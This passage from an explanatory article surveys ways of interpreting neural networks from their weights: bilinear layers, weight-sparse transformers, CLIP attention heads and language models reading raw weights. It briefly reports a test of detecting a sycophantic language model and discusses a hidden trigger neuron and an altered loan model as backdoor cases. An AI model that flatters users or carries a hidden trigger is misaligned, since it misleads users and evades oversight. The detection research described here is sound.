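x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

At (3, 1) the formula gives 4 − 1 = 3, and it holds for any other input. IG with a zero baseline attributes 1.5 of that output to each feature. The zeros on the diagonal show that each feature contributes nothing without the other, which can't be seen from the IG values.

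Pearce and colleagues trained a network with one bilinear layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and displayed the eigenvectors for each digit as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. One negative eigenvector detected an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 has its horizontal stroke. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large enough to matter.

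Several results support interpreting these patterns as pen strokes, although a pattern that looks like a stroke could be as misleading as a plausible heatmap. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The strongest patterns were also similar in networks trained separately, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. In networks trained without safeguards against overfitting, the patterns focused on a few pixels near the edge. Adding random noise to the training images replaced these artefacts with digit-like shapes.

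In an interpretability competition, contestants had to work out the rule a network had learned, which was to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. An earlier solution used the dataset and a hint. In a bilinear network trained on the same task, one large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector showed the picture. This one pattern is enough to detect both versions because its product with the input is squared, and the picture and its negative give products of opposite sign but the same square.

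This only works if the network was built with this architecture, and the competition's original network was not. In language models, bilinear layers perform better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than the best gated layers. Pearce and colleagues found no loss of quality for the same training time and a marginal loss for the same amount of data.

Depth is a greater obstacle because a second bilinear layer multiplies the quadratic outputs of the first, which gives products of four inputs, and each further layer doubles that number. Attention adds its own dependence on the input. For language models, Pearce and colleagues therefore study one layer at a time and describe its inputs and outputs with features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on activations. They then used the weights to work out how these features interact, and found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of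 the next word after "not".

### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to make weights readable is to train a weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are forced to zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* whether each remaining weight has a describable purpose. They tested two sparse transformers, one for Python code with about 99% of its weights at zero and one for children's-style stories with about 98%, along with two ordinary, dense models.

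Researchers set a given weight to zero and recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the token is a number". The best rule had to pass two tests.

- **Recovery.** Restoring the weight only where the rule applies should undo most of the damage.
- **Inverse.** Restoring it only where the rule does not apply should undo little of it.

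Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's average error by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves 0.002 of the increase, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves 0.009, the inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, and a score of at least 0.75 passes. A rule that applies to more than half the text fails automatically, because a rule that always applies would otherwise pass.

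| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rules | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The last column is the most trustworthy. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which is more than this column supports. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed reliably. One of these weights mattered around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted". Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description.

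Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim explain weights, but not from the weights alone. They call a weight interpretable if a rule predicts when it matters, and they can find out when it matters only by running the model on text. The rule also doesn't specify what the weight does in those cases.

In a dense model, a single weight may take part in many unrelated calculations. Parameter decomposition is meant to solve this by splitting the weights into learned components that each have a recognisable function. Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. proposed versions in 2025. These methods also need data to find the components, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim question whether the components reflect the model's own computation or the objective used to find them.

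### Reading attention heads in CLIP

The model CLIP places images and text in one shared space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". This lets researchers read its weights more directly, by comparing directions inside the image network with words. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP's attention heads without using any images.

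The output of an attention head is A·X·W, where X holds the representations of the image patches, A holds the attention weights and W is a fixed matrix. A determines which patches the information comes from, and W determines what the head takes from them and adds to the residual stream. Gentile and colleagues split W by singular value decomposition:

W = Σₘ σₘ uₘvₘᵀ

Each term describes one operation, in which the head measures how much of direction uₘ is present in a patch and adds direction vₘ in proportion, scaled by σₘ. Each direction is then expressed as a combination of a few concepts from a long list, with preference given to concepts that are related to one another.

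In the last four layers of a 24-layer CLIP model, many directions had coherent descriptions. One head's strongest direction was described as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another's as "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Gentile and colleagues also changed the strength of selected directions, and report that this reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues and improved its classifications without retraining. Successful edits are better evidence than coherent word lists, because a search that prefers related words will tend to find them.

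The analysis leaves out A, which depends on the image. It can therefore show that a head is able to pass on redness, but it can't show when the head attends to a red patch. It also doesn't measure how often patches contain the direction that the head responds to. A direction with a strength of 1 that images often contain can add more than a direction with a strength of 10 that no image contains. The descriptions also depend on a list of concepts and on CLIP's text network, not just on the image network's weights.

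### Asking a language model to read the weights

All the methods so far apply a fixed calculation to the weights. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues instead gave raw weights to GPT-6 Astra as text. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, they reported that Astra could name the game a small network had learned to play. They also reported that it raised a small language model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of that model's weights. Astra couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it succeeded when it could also inspect their attention patterns, which exist only when a model runs on an input.

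Ahmed tested whether a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, could read a network's structure from its weights. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude every weight as text, without tools or the names of the datasets and classes. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, Claude named the dataset with 90% and 92% confidence. It had correctly noticed that the output weights divide the ten classes into a group of four (the vehicles) and a group of six (the animals).

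To find out where the class names came from, Ahmed reordered the outputs of one network so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the group of four at its new positions, but it named the classes in CIFAR-10's usual order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. When he scrambled the weights within each layer, which ruined the classifier, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10 with 45% confidence.

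Claude also named CIFAR-10 as the training data for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and it said that a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy was for animal photographs. It was good at arithmetic on the first and last layers, and worked out, for example, that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Ahmed found no sign that it followed the calculation through the middle layers. Most of these results come from single runs with one model, and they don't refute what Takehi and colleagues report about another model.

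Specialised training may help language models read weights. Ahmed mentions Weight Oracles, language models fine-tuned for this task, which simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy using outside code. However, simulating a network on an input amounts to running a forward pass, and someone must still choose which inputs to simulate.

### Are the weights enough?

Sharkey and colleagues argue that a network's parameters, together with its nonlinearities, implement its mechanisms, and that the activations are what those mechanisms work on. A catalogue of activations can show what a network represents without explaining how the network computes it. They consider the field's neglect of this question a general problem. Pearce and colleagues similarly object that gradient-based approximations of how features interact give only weak guarantees for inputs other than those used to compute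 them.

The mechanisms are in the weights, but it doesn't follow that people can recognise them there. The weights determine what the network would do on every possible input, including inputs that will never occur. With interference, for example, a strong connection between two units may have no effect on any real text. The enormous weights in the bank's altered loan model likewise cancelled out for every real applicant. One has to know something about the inputs to decide which connections matter in use.

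Using a dataset to correct the weights makes the result depend on the choice of inputs, which reading the weights was meant to avoid. Suppose someone corrects the connections in the classifier with the trigger neuron by averaging over ordinary pictures. The trigger neuron is off in all of them, so its corrected connection to the "dog" score is 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test would also find that removing this connection's weight changes no predictions on those pictures. Neither the trigger's connection nor interference has any effect there, so both procedures treat them the same way and can't show whether the trigger's connection would matter on other pictures.

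The weights can still be used to choose which input to try. Someone who notices the trigger neuron's weight of 10 can turn that one pixel white, run the network and see the score rise by 1. WeightLens similarly uses the connections to pick candidate tokens, then runs them. This is easy when one pixel or token is enough. But if the trigger is a relation between distant parts of a text, as with the unit for things already mentioned, no single token will activate the unit, and there is no general method yet for working out from the weights which text would activate it.
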